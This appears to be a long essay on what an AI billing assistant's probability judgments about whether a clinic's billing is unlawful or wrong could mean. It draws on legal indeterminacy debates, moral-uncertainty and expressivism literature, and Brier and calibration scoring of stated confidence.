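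Vague words seem to support this second denial. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect on the law depends on both the meaning of its words and the principles lawyers use to interpret them. One possible principle is that a vague statute changes the law only as far as its indisputable core. Tom's contract would then be valid unless it was clearly sacrilegious, however vague "sacrilegious" is. Dworkin prefers instead to ask which reading best advances the principles and policies that would justify the statute. For the tariff, that means asking whether the public has better reason to pay for an hour of a clinician's attention or for an hour of the work that treatment requires.

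Someone could object that the law makes the billing neither unlawful nor lawful, because nobody in authority has decided whether notes count. Dworkin thinks this kind of argument treats the law as a person who might have said yes, no or nothing. "The billing is not unlawful" only denies that the billing is unlawful, so it can be true even if no official has declared the billing lawful.

That seems to favour the clinic, but the insurer can make the same kind of argument. It can argue that nobody is entitled to public money unless the tariff provides for the payment, and that the tariff does not provide for notes. Criminal courts in many countries resolve real doubts about a statute in the defendant's favour, while an agency guarding public funds would prefer the opposite default. Dworkin would say that there is a right answer about which default applies, but his opponents can reply that this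 question is indeterminate too.

Dworkin considers the related objection that it may be unclear whether a contract is even a doubtful case. He replies that opponents who sort statements into true, false and neither cannot also say that it is indeterminate which of the three applies. He concedes in a footnote that the reader may feel the objector "has been cheated", since a judge could still face exactly that difficulty, but he considers this a problem for the three-way sorting, which his opponents proposed.

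It is harder to explain what makes one answer right when well-informed lawyers still disagree. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, defends Dworkin but accepts that his theory depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions, because Dworkin thinks legal arguments are arguments about political morality. For that reason, an essay in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association treats disagreement about values as a challenge to Dworkin. If both readings of the tariff fit its history, and neither serves a more important value than the other, it is hard to see what makes one correct.

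If he is right, "60% likely to be unlawful" expresses ordinary uncertainty about an existing answer, like a historian's 60% confidence that Richard did it. It also differs from a forecast of how a court will rule. An assistant could be 80% confident that the best reading excludes notes but only 30% confident that the local court will agree.

### Vague terms and borderline claims

The tariff's problem is mostly ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) explains the usual distinction, in which an ambiguous term has several separate meanings, while a vague term has a single meaning with fuzzy boundaries. "60-minute session" is ambiguous because it could mean time with the patient or time spent on the patient. The second meaning is also vague. Writing up the appointment is clearly time spent on the patient and reading the newspaper clearly isn't, but reading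 a research article about a condition that three of the clinician's patients have is a borderline case.

If a thousand clinicians each spend slightly less of the last quarter of an hour on the patient than the one before, the first clinician's claim is plainly lawful and the last one's is plainly false. Nobody could identify the first false claim, and it seems odd to think that a fraction of a second could make a claim false.

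Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, concludes that courts frequently cannot decide a case by giving effect to the law's requirements, and cannot always treat like cases alike. His later book, *Vagueness in Law*, adds that the law itself is vague, not only its language, because its non-linguistic resources are commonly vague too. This answers Dworkin's point about interpretation, because if the purposes and principles a judge consults are as vague as the words, consulting them may not produce a sharp line. Endicott treats the judge's duty to resolve the dispute as a separate one, which she can perform well even when the law does not determine the result.

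On Endicott's view, an assistant makes a category mistake if it says it is 60% confident that a borderline claim is false, because there is no existing answer to be confident in. It might instead use 60% to mean that the claim is somewhat nearer to the clear cases of falsity than to the clear cases of truth, but that isn't a probability. In the same way, a man with thinning hair may be closer to bald than not without being 60% likely to be bald.

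Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that a vague term either applies or doesn't apply in every case. *Vagueness and the Law* contrasts their theory with one on which vague terms are only partly defined, so that there is no fact of the matter about borderline cases. If the epistemicists are right, there is a sharp line somewhere among the thousand clinicians, but no one can ever find it. The 60% would then represent ignorance that no research could remove. This theory preserves the ordinary logic that Dworkin relies on, but it requires believing that English speakers have fixed a boundary precise to the half-second without noticing.

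According to *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007), the philosopher Roy Sorensen equates judges' decisions about borderline cases with lying, partly because he thinks that those cases have true answers. Calling this lying is harsh, because judges have to decide such cases. The charge better fits an assistant that announces a firm verdict on a borderline claim, because an assistant is free to say that it does not know.

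### Conflicting but proper methods

The American legal realists, lawyers and scholars active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, found indeterminacy in legal argument itself. According to Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who has reconstructed their views, they held that legal reasoning is indeterminate in most of the cases that reach an appeal court, because lawyers have equally proper but conflicting ways to interpret the same materials (Leiter Reports blog, 2009). In 1950 Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, published a long list of accepted maxims for reading statutes, each paired with another accepted maxim that supported the opposite reading.

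The clinic's lawyer could argue that a court should read a tariff as the profession has always understood it, while the insurer could argue that a court should follow the tariff's wording when public money is involved. Courts accept both kinds of argument. If no further rule ranks them, legal reasoning can justify either result.

Leslie Green, another legal philosopher, asked why this indeterminacy would be limited to appeals. If judges have conflicting methods available, they have them in every case, so even the case of the 20-minute appointment billed as an hour should be indeterminate. Leiter treats this as an important challenge in Leiter Reports' *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (2024), and his reply starts from the realists' claim that the competing methods are equally legitimate. One natural way to limit the indeterminacy is to count a method as legitimate only where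 judges would accept an argument that uses it. No judge would accept an argument that 20 minutes with a patient and 40 at lunch make an hour's session, so every legitimate method leads to the same result in that case.

Indeterminate law can still produce predictable rulings. Leiter Reports (2022) stresses that most realists expected appeal courts to follow patterns, because judges respond in similar ways to recurring types of situation. Jerome Frank, who thought the law far more indeterminate, was an outlier. For most realists, then, 60% makes sense as a forecast of how a court would rule. To improve it, the assistant would need facts the tariff does not mention, such as whether the clinicians worked hard for the full hour and whether other clinics bill in the same way.

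Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, argues that hard cases don't undermine the claim that right answers exist, and only modestly weaken the separate claim that lawyers can find them. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers indeterminacy merely from lawyers' disagreement. It has less force against Leiter's version of indeterminacy, in which the lawyers have made no mistake and have nothing left to discover. Hsin, in *Law Without Absolutes*, likewise reads the realists and their forerunner Oliver Wendell Holmes as showing that law is indeterminate in principle as well as in practice.

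### Law as a forecast

Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, took prediction further than most realists did. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he wrote that by "the law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He recommended looking at law from the view of a bad man who cares nothing for legal reasoning and wants to know what will happen to him if he is caught. On this view, "60% likely to be unlawful" means a 60% chance that a court would rule against the clinic, and we can check a set of such forecasts against the rulings.

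This makes Holmes's account attractive to anyone who wants to test an AI system, but the account has serious problems as an explanation of what "unlawful" means. A judge wondering whether the tariff excludes notes is not trying to predict her own ruling. And if the assistant learned that the judge was an old friend of the clinic's owner, it should lower its estimate of the chance of a ruling against the clinic without changing its reading of the tariff.

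Hart compared the prediction theory of law to a confusion about games. A scorer's ruling is final, but that doesn't make "the score is whatever the scorer says" the game's only rule. Players can still say that the scorer got it wrong, and lawyers can say the same about a court.

Most billing also never reaches a court, so the forecast usually has to be that a court would rule against the clinic if it ruled on this claim. Different courts might rule differently, in which case the 60% has no definite meaning until the assistant specifies the court.

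### Whether a ruling reveals the answer or creates it

Suppose the appeal court rules in the spring that notes never count. Dworkin would say that the court, unless it made a mistake, has reported what the law already was in January, when the clinic sent its claim. Hart would say that the court has made new law if the question was in the penumbra. Holmes would say that the event the lawyers were forecasting has happened.

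In civil cases, courts normally apply a new ruling to earlier conduct, so the clinic may have to repay the money from January. This practice fits Dworkin's account well but does not prove it, because a court can have good reasons to backdate a rule it has just made, such as treating everyone who billed this way alike.

A US dispute about a dredge shows why this matters for scoring a probability. An injured worker could sue his employer as a seaman only if the dredge he worked on was a "vessel". According to Heydari and Leowald, the appeal court thought the question was settled by an earlier ruling that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction* (2005), the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's decision and held that the dredge was a vessel.

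A lawyer who had said "95% likely not to be a vessel" would have predicted the appeal court's ruling well and the Supreme Court's badly. Whether she was also wrong about the law at the time depends on whether rulings reveal the law or make it. If they reveal it, she and the appeal court were both wrong all along. If the appeal court's ruling made law for the courts below it, she described that law accurately until the Supreme Court changed it.

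We can therefore always use a ruling to check a forecast of that ruling, but we can use it to check a judgment about the earlier law only if it reveals what that law was. Anyone who uses court decisions as reference answers has to choose whether they are testing forecasts of rulings or judgments about the earlier law.

### How common indeterminacy is

Estimates of how often legal questions lack a right answer run from almost never to always. Dworkin thinks such questions are so rare in a mature legal system "as to be exotic". Endicott thinks they arise "frequently". The legal realists, as Leiter describes them, find indeterminacy in most appeals. Pi, in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, claims to prove that neither precedents nor statutes can constrain the legally correct outcome of any dispute, because neither examples nor language can determine a rule. That argument would seem to apply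 equally well to the rules of chess, which people follow without much trouble. It also gives no reason to think the question about notes is more open than the question about lunch.

Solum (2008), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, rejects the claim that any result can be derived in any case, because in easy cases some outcomes cannot be legally correct. He argues that weaker versions of the claim are true but have less radical implications. Writers who agree with him often point out that nobody violates antitrust law by writing the first paragraph of an article. Such examples are correct but hand-picked, so they tell us little about how many actual disputes the law leaves open.

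Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different cases. People who agree about what a court would do have little reason to pay for a trial, so courts see an unusual sample. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and 1,000 of them raise a legal question with no clear answer. If one in ten of those goes to court, but only one in a thousand of the others, the courts hear 100 unclear cases and 99 clear ones. Half of the judges' work would then be on unclear law, although 99% of claims raise no difficulty. (The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on their being exact.)

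Solum's point about easy cases and Leiter's claim about appeals can therefore both be true. But selection does not reconcile Leiter with Dworkin, because they disagree about the same hard appeals.

Even if few legal questions lack a right answer, that is weak evidence that a question the billing assistant has flagged has one. The assistant reads every claim, and most are routine, so most probably have determinate answers. But it raises an alarm only about claims that look odd, and those will include an unusually large share of both plain frauds and open questions.

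### Models that return one reading

Language models can make an open question look closed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the process by which people would have argued about it. They accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful, but they object when the user never learns that there was a choice.

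Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main legal example is *Snell*, an insurance dispute in which one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court asked a language model about the word's ordinary meaning, though the court decided the case on another ground and never ruled on the word. The model's answer was that installing such a trampoline "can be considered part of landscaping", and it included an explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that other prompts produced the opposite answer.

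Using a model in this way assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question the first. "Landscaping" could mean changing how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the outdoor environment more generally, and the dispute was about which of these the policy covered. A judge would normally compare the definitions, weigh the policy considerations and publish reasons that others could challenge, whereas the model presented a choice between meanings as if it were an ordinary fact.

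In another of their examples, an animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. This question, by contrast, is largely about how heat affects dogs, so one confident answer seems fine.

The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often models collapse ambiguity. It also sets aside the debate about whether legal meaning is ever fully determinate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise takes no side between Hart and Dworkin, though it predicts that law will be an incomplete guide for AI systems in some situations. Setting the debate aside leaves a gap in the trampoline argument, because someone who agrees with Dworkin can accept that "landscaping" has three meanings and still think that the policy, properly interpreted, used one of them. But even then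 the user should have seen the alternatives, because the model's choice might be wrong.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one way to find open questions. A content moderation system gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, it sends the case to the people who wrote the policy. The clinic's assistant could do the same with the tariff. But verdicts may also differ on settled law that the model has learned poorly, so a difference is a reason to reread the tariff, not proof that it is ambiguous. The model may also give the same verdict every time because its training favoured one reading, even if the tariff allows others.

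### Law as a program

Heydari and Leowald are more optimistic that law is determinate. They propose that a language model translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, an existing programming language for law, and that a separate program check the result. The checker is deterministic, so it can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the formalised rules. Its results could also be used as the reward for training the model.

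This works only if much of law is determinate once people have settled the facts and their similarity to those of earlier cases, and Heydari and Leowald argue that it is. One of their examples is the German rules on deadlines. If an event on 31 January starts a one-month period, the period ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or public holiday. People can work this out without a theory of interpretation. Many rules about dates, taxes and benefits work similarly, and Catala has helped find an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

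For standards such as "reasonable", the checker can confirm only that an argument covers every required factor in the right order. In a test of whether the US Congress may regulate an activity, for instance, it can confirm that somebody answered whether the activity is "economic in nature", but not that the answer is correct.

Heydari and Leowald expect this open area to shrink as courts decide more cases. Drawing on the philosopher John Horty, they imagine a court that has held a moped to be a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must treat a fast motorised scooter as a vehicle too. It cannot call a child's tricycle a vehicle, because a tricycle is slow and recreational. An ambulance involves a reason no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way.

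The phrase about resemblance is the weak point. Suppose a court has held that a clinician's phone call to the patient's family doctor counts towards the 60 minutes because treatment depends on it. The clinic will argue that treatment depends on notes too, and the insurer will say that the notes are mainly for the clinic's own records. Both sides accept the earlier ruling but dispute which reason the new case presents. Deciding whether the notes resemble the call would settle the classification, so assuming an answer assumes much of what they dispute. New precedents close some questions, as Heydari and Leowald say, but they also give lawyers new comparisons to argue over.

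They also acknowledge that they have not tested the system against other legal AI, and that a program that encodes the wrong rule will lead the checker to certify a wrong conclusion. In Catala, two exceptions that apply at once produce a conflict error, and a case that no rule covers produces an empty result. The language can therefore expose some ambiguities and gaps, but not necessarily the ambiguity in the tariff. A programmer could define a session's length as time with the patient, which makes it 45 minutes, or as that time plus the time spent on notes, which makes it 60. Both programs could pass every consistency check and still give different results for the clinic's claim. Tests based on worked examples would catch the wrong definition only if somebody had already published an example that includes notes.

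## Whether moral classifications have right answers

Now suppose the insurer makes a drafting error when it rewrites the tariff, so that any appointment longer than 40 minutes counts as a 60-minute session. A court confirms that reading. The manager knows that the clause is a mistake. The clinic cuts its hour-long appointments to 45 minutes, states the true length on every claim and collects the full fee. Each patient loses 15 minutes, and the money comes from a fixed public budget that also pays for other people's treatment.

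This billing is plainly lawful and deceives nobody, but the assistant could still conclude that it is wrong. Some people would agree, because the clinic is taking money meant for care that it doesn't give. Others would say that the insurer wrote the tariff, can correct it at any time, and would itself hold a clinic to a badly drafted clause that saved the insurer money. The two sides can know all the facts and still disagree. If the assistant puts the probability that the billing is wrong at 60%, it is not obvious what would make that a good estimate.

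### No final ruling

Courts must rule even where the law is unclear, but nothing similar ends a moral dispute. If an ethics committee condemned the billing and dismissed the manager, she could accept its power to do so and still consistently say that it was mistaken about right and wrong. The assistant could try to predict the committee's decision, as Holmes predicted court rulings, but that prediction would not establish whether the billing was wrong.

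*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when one is unsure what morality requires, argues that people are too confident in their moral views. It reports that on other subjects, people who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. It says moral confidence can't be directly checked in this way because fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. That seems to be the wrong reason, since the truths of arithmetic are also necessary and any teacher can mark an arithmetic test. Moral confidence can't be checked this way because people who disagree about ethics have no set of correct answers that they all accept.

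They suggest looking at changes of mind instead. Someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing) and becomes an egalitarian a year later was probably overconfident. This method would catch some overconfident people, but not those who are wrong and never reconsider.

### What a 60% probability of "wrong" could mean

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. On this view, if the assistant is 60% confident in a moral classification, it is normally ignorant of such a truth, as it might be of an existing legal rule it had failed to find. Realists can still accept that some moral questions have no answer. "Wrong" may have borderline cases, and there may be no fact about whether fairness to the public outweighs keeping a struggling clinic open. Even when a moral question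 has an answer, nobody could say when a bet on it should be paid out.

Relativists think that acts are wrong only relative to some standard, usually a community's. On this view, "The billing is wrong" is incomplete until somebody says whose standard applies. The billing might be 90% likely to be wrong by the medical profession's standards and 20% likely by those of billing consultancies. Once the assistant has picked a community, surveys and professional codes are good but not conclusive evidence, because people can misapply their own standards, for example by excusing a trick they condemned in a rival.

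On some views, the standard for a moral judgment comes from a single person. Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* quotes a definition of ethical subjectivism that includes the claim that a moral judgment is true if and only if it accurately reports the sentiments of the person who holds it. Suikkanen says almost everyone rejects this claim. One problem is that it makes moral uncertainty hard to understand, since a clinician who is unsure whether the billing is wrong may be quite sure that she dislikes it.

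The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found a related problem in an account that links a community's shared preferences to beliefs about what ought to happen. On that account, anyone who knows what they believe can't be morally uncertain. He suspects that people have genuine beliefs about moral issues and hold them with ordinary degrees of confidence.

Expressivists deny that moral language describes anything. On their view, "the billing is wrong" expresses a desire-like attitude such as disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* outlines a version in which the attitude is acceptance of a norm about conduct or emotion. Non-cognitivists hold the corresponding view about the mind, that moral judgments are desire-like attitudes and not beliefs. If non-cognitivism is correct, it is unclear what the assistant's 60% could be a probability of.

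### Smith's challenge to expressivists

Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002) turned this into an argument against non-cognitivism. According to Lenman's *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003), Smith distinguishes three ways in which such judgments vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, robustness is how stable that confidence is when new information arrives, and importance is how much the person thinks is at stake. A clinician might be nearly certain that the billing is a minor wrong and only faintly suspect that eating meat is a terrible one. A person whose firm opinions change with each newspaper she reads has certitude without robustness.

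Desires seem to vary only in strength and in stability over time, the two features listed in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, a later reply to Smith. Stability can represent robustness, but the strength of the clinician's disapproval can't represent both her certitude and how serious she thinks the wrong is.

An expressivist might try to account for both certitude and importance by treating a moral judgment as a desire to have a desire. The strength of the outer desire would be certitude, and the strength of the inner one would be importance. Smith objects that this assignment is arbitrary, since it could just as well be reversed. The account also gets motivation wrong. The person only wants to have the inner desire, so that desire doesn't motivate them, and a strong outer desire would always outweigh a weak one, regardless of importance. But people sometimes care more about a small chance of doing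 something terrible than about the near-certainty of doing something trivially wrong.

Lenman replies that expressivists can identify certitude with a person's confidence that an improved version of herself, perhaps better informed and cleverer, would disapprove of the act. On this account, importance is how strongly that improved self would disapprove. The clinician, for example, thinks it very likely that her improved self would mildly disapprove of the billing. Lenman offers the account as a counterexample to Smith's claim that no such account is possible, and does not claim that it is true.

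Michael Ridge's reply added the strength of the person's desire to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and Moral Certitude*, attacked both replies. As Ridge reports it, one of their objections is that certitude needs a scale from 0 to 1, with complete certainty at the top, but desire has no natural maximum, because however much people want something, they could want it more.

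*Moral Uncertainty*, which Bykvist co-wrote, develops other objections. On Lenman's account, the clinician's moral uncertainty is only uncertainty about the psychology of an imaginary person, her cleverer self. But she could know exactly what that self would think and still wonder whether it would be right. On Ridge's account, falling in love would make her less sure that the billing is wrong, because the new desire would make her moral desire relatively weaker. If Ridge measured certainty by the desire's absolute strength instead, a depression that drained her energy could also destroy her moral certainty. Ridge has since given up the account.

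### Blame, plans and probabilities

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that expressivists already need the extra structure to explain what moral words mean inside complex sentences. "The billing is not wrong" cannot just express a lack of disapproval, because someone who has never heard of the clinic also lacks disapproval. Mark Schroeder suggested an attitude he called "being for". On his account, to think the billing wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think it not wrong is to be for not blaming them.

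This gives Sepielli two quantities that can vary independently. Certitude is how strongly someone is for the blame, and importance is how severe the blame is. The clinician is strongly for mildly blaming the manager and weakly for severely blaming people who eat meat. Sepielli concludes that any expressivist theory that can handle complex sentences can also meet Smith's challenge.

Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, accept that the two quantities can vary independently, but they doubt that the first is certitude. A utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong and yet not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good. Depression raises a similar problem, since being for something is a motivational attitude and a depressed person may lose motivation without losing certainty.

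Bykvist and Olson also reject Sepielli's way of fixing the top of the scale. Just as probability theory gives a probability of 1 to the claim that something or other will happen, Sepielli says that people must be fully for "blaming or not blaming". Somebody who is strongly but not fully for blaming the manager would then be even more strongly for blaming or not blaming her. They compare this to being more in favour of "being happy or not being happy" than of being happy, which seems absurd.

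One of their objections applies directly to splitting an accusation into factual and moral parts. People can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that any moral theory is true, and the assistant can apparently be surer about the length of an appointment than about whether the billing is wrong. But if the factual judgment is a belief and the moral judgment is a desire-like attitude, it is unclear how anyone could compare confidence in the two, even if both run from 0 to 1. An assistant that reported "95% on the minutes, 60% on the wrongness" might be giving two quantities as unrelated as a temperature and a weight.

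Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, replaces desires with plans, which are more like beliefs because they should be consistent with each other. People often have conflicting desires, but it is incoherent to plan both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home. In his view, to think the billing is wrong is to plan to adopt attitudes such as blame and resentment towards it. He offers two accounts of what it would mean to plan this to degree 0.6.

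On the first account, a plan is a set of dispositions to do the thing, look for ways to do it, and avoid reconsidering. The clinician plans to degree 0.6 if she would show these dispositions in 60% of the relevant situations. Simon Goldstein has argued that a rational person's degrees of planning, understood this way, obey the rules of probability. For example, the degree to which someone plans to do one or the other of two incompatible things should equal the sum of the degrees for each. Julia Staffel, whom Beddor cites, has examined whether expressivists can use the standard arguments for those rules.

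On the second account, a plan is a special kind of belief about oneself. The 60% is then the clinician's credence, or degree of belief, that she will blame the manager, provided that this credence also guides what she does. It is easy to compare with her credence about the minutes, since both are credences in ordinary factual claims. Beddor holds that this account is still expressivist, though it may seem not to be, because the belief is about blame and has no moral content.

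Beddor considers someone who says she fully plans to blame people for eating meat but has doubts about whether it is wrong. This sounds coherent, but his account implies that it isn't. He replies that the remark is odder than it first seems, and that other expressivist theories have the same problem. The second reply helps him against other expressivists but gives realists no reason to accept expressivism.

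Newer replies to Smith take different approaches. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* starts from Spinoza's remark that wavering between contrary emotions is to the emotions what doubt is to the imagination. According to *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, Ridge now holds that expressivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certitude. The same paper says the earlier replies to Smith "have all been found wanting", but every critique it cites for this is by Bykvist and Olson.

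Expressivists have a decent answer to Smith's original point, because an attitude towards blame has enough dimensions. They have had more trouble showing that one of those dimensions is a probability, which is what the assistant's 60% is meant to be.

### Whether moral doubt should affect decisions

People seem to have two kinds of uncertainty, empirical (about the facts) and normative (about what is right or wrong). In studies for a dissertation on complex moral cases, Theisen found two psychological dimensions that closely track this distinction. Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds should affect decisions in the same way.

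The usual way to handle doubt about facts is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot find out which. If partial relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. In at least one important sense of "ought", Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

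Sepielli thinks that people should take account of moral doubt too, and *Moral Uncertainty* takes the same view. In an example from the book, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would either save Anne, leaving her at half of normal welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of normal welfare. She is certain that she should add up welfare, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

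| Susan's choice | Value if only Anne's welfare counts | Value if both count equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If moral doubt works like factual doubt, Susan should split the drug, although she knows that this is not the best act on either moral view. Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the comparison and think that what she ought to do depends on which moral view is true. On their view, she should give Charlotte the whole vial if Charlotte's welfare counts equally and give it all to Anne if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, so she should not split it in either case.

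MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord extend the case by supposing that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded about chimpanzees after long reflection. Paying seems sensible, but on either moral view the best course is to give the drug to the right patient straight away and keep the $5. Someone who thinks Susan ought to do what is in fact right therefore has trouble explaining why she should stop to think.

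In his slides *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, Weatherson agrees that good people respond to uncertainty about physical facts but denies that they respond the same way to uncertainty about morality. He thinks they are sensitive to what morality actually requires, not to their guesses about it. One of his arguments concerns a motive that philosophers call moral fetishism. A manager who ends the billing because there is a 60% chance that it is wrong seems to care about keeping her conscience clean, when she should care about the patients who lose a quarter of an hour.

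Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, replies that people can act on moral probabilities without being motivated by rightness as such, that being motivated by it isn't bad, and that the quality of someone's motives doesn't determine what she should do. *Moral Uncertainty* adds that a good person can care both about the patients and about whether she is acting wrongly.

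The paper also points out that Weatherson allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. "Cowardly" is a thick term, like "cruel". If the risk of cowardice can count, it is hard to see why the manager should not be allowed to consider the risk that the billing is greedy. This narrows the dispute considerably, since many people's moral doubts are about whether an act is greedy, unfair or disloyal.

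Weatherson also raises a regress objection. If Susan should allow for her doubts about morality, perhaps she should also allow for her doubts about how to do that, and so on without end. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a person might have doubts at any given level without having them at every level at once, and that the same question arises for any theory of rational choice.

Harman objects that if what people ought to do depends on how probable they think different moral claims are, then a man who is certain that a hideous practice is permissible seems to do nothing wrong by taking part in it, and seems to deserve no blame. In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) says Harman argues that the only way to avoid such implications makes the view uninteresting.

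Sepielli answers by using "epistemic" probabilities, roughly those that the available reasons support, rather than the person's actual confidence, so the man's certainty doesn't justify him. Sepielli thinks the resulting theory is still interesting because it specifies what would count as people's best try at doing what they have objective reason to do.

The comparison between moral and factual doubt is persuasive as a basis for advice. Susan cannot follow the instruction "do whatever is in fact right", just as Jill cannot follow "prescribe the drug that cures". But Harman's worry is serious for software. Training might leave an assistant 90% confident that a harmless billing practice is gravely wrong, and if only its own confidence mattered, it would have good reason to act on that belief. Sepielli's amendment removes the problem in principle, but somebody would still have to work out what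 probability the moral arguments support, without known correct answers to check it against.

### The same vote on three views

Suppose that 100 clinicians read the agreed facts about the 45-minute appointments and 60 of them call the billing wrong. For a realist, the vote is evidence, but the other 40 may be right. For a relativist who takes "wrong" to mean contrary to the profession's standards, the vote comes closer to being the answer, though a split like this may show that the profession has no single standard on the point. For an expressivist, 60 people have expressed an attitude that the other 40 have not, and an assistant that sides with the 60 expresses the same attitude. A score that compares the assistant's 60% with this vote would measure something different on each view, and whoever publishes the score needs to say which they intend.

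None of this changes the factual part of the accusation. A realist, a relativist and an expressivist would all check the same time stamps to find out when the clinician left the room. This holds even under the one theory here that might seem to threaten it, Schroeder's idea (discussed by Bykvist and Olson) that ordinary belief is itself a form of being for. To believe that the clinician left at 10:45 would then be to be for proceeding as if she did, but the belief would still be mistaken if she left at 10:30.

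## Testing calibration on the facts

An auditor can check the facts without taking any view on the tariff or on ethics, so the billing assistant's confidence in them can be tested. Testing claims about minutes and payments mostly requires paying for enough audits, but claims about what people knew or intended are much harder to test.

### How to score a factual claim

The claim needs to be worded so that an outsider could check it. "On 3 March the clinician spent less than 50 minutes with the 10:00 patient" is better than "The clinic cuts its sessions short", because two auditors with the same records could disagree about what counts as short. Whoever runs the test should also decide in advance which records settle the claim. The assistant then gives a probability that the claim is true before anyone checks, and ideally before anyone has mentioned fraud, since an accusation can affect its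 judgment of the facts. An auditor supplies the reference answer, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the answers:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the assistant's probability for claim i, and yᵢ is the reference answer. Zero is a perfect score. Suppose the assistant assigns 80% to each of 100 claims, and 62 prove true. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (62 × 0.04 + 38 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.268. The assistant would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, if it had expressed complete uncertainty by assigning 50% to every claim.

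The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a probability q of being true, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. An assistant that thinks a claim is 62% likely to be true therefore cannot expect to improve its score by saying 80%.

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, for example 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of claims that proved true:

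ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |pₖ − tₖ|

For bin k, nₖ is the number of claims, pₖ the average stated probability and tₖ the share that proved true. All 100 of the assistant's claims are in one bin, so its ECE is |0.80 − 0.62| = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

An assistant can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it had said 62% about every claim, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have told from its answers which files to open first. If it had instead given 95% to 60 claims, of which 57 were true, and 12.5% to the other 40, of which five were true, its ECE would again have been zero, but its Brier score would have been lower, at 0.072 instead of 0.236.

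The ECE also depends on where the tester draws the bins. Suppose 41 of 50 claims stated at 72% confidence prove true, and 34 of 50 stated at 78%. In a single bin for 70–80%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 75% raises the ECE to 10 points.

Chance also affects the score. A well-calibrated assistant that makes 100 independent claims at 80% confidence will usually be right about 72 to 88 of them, so 62 is a clear failure. But claims from one clinic are rarely independent. If the assistant misunderstood how the calendar works, that one mistake could make all of them wrong.

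### What models' stated probabilities are worth

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, and therefore best, score of 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

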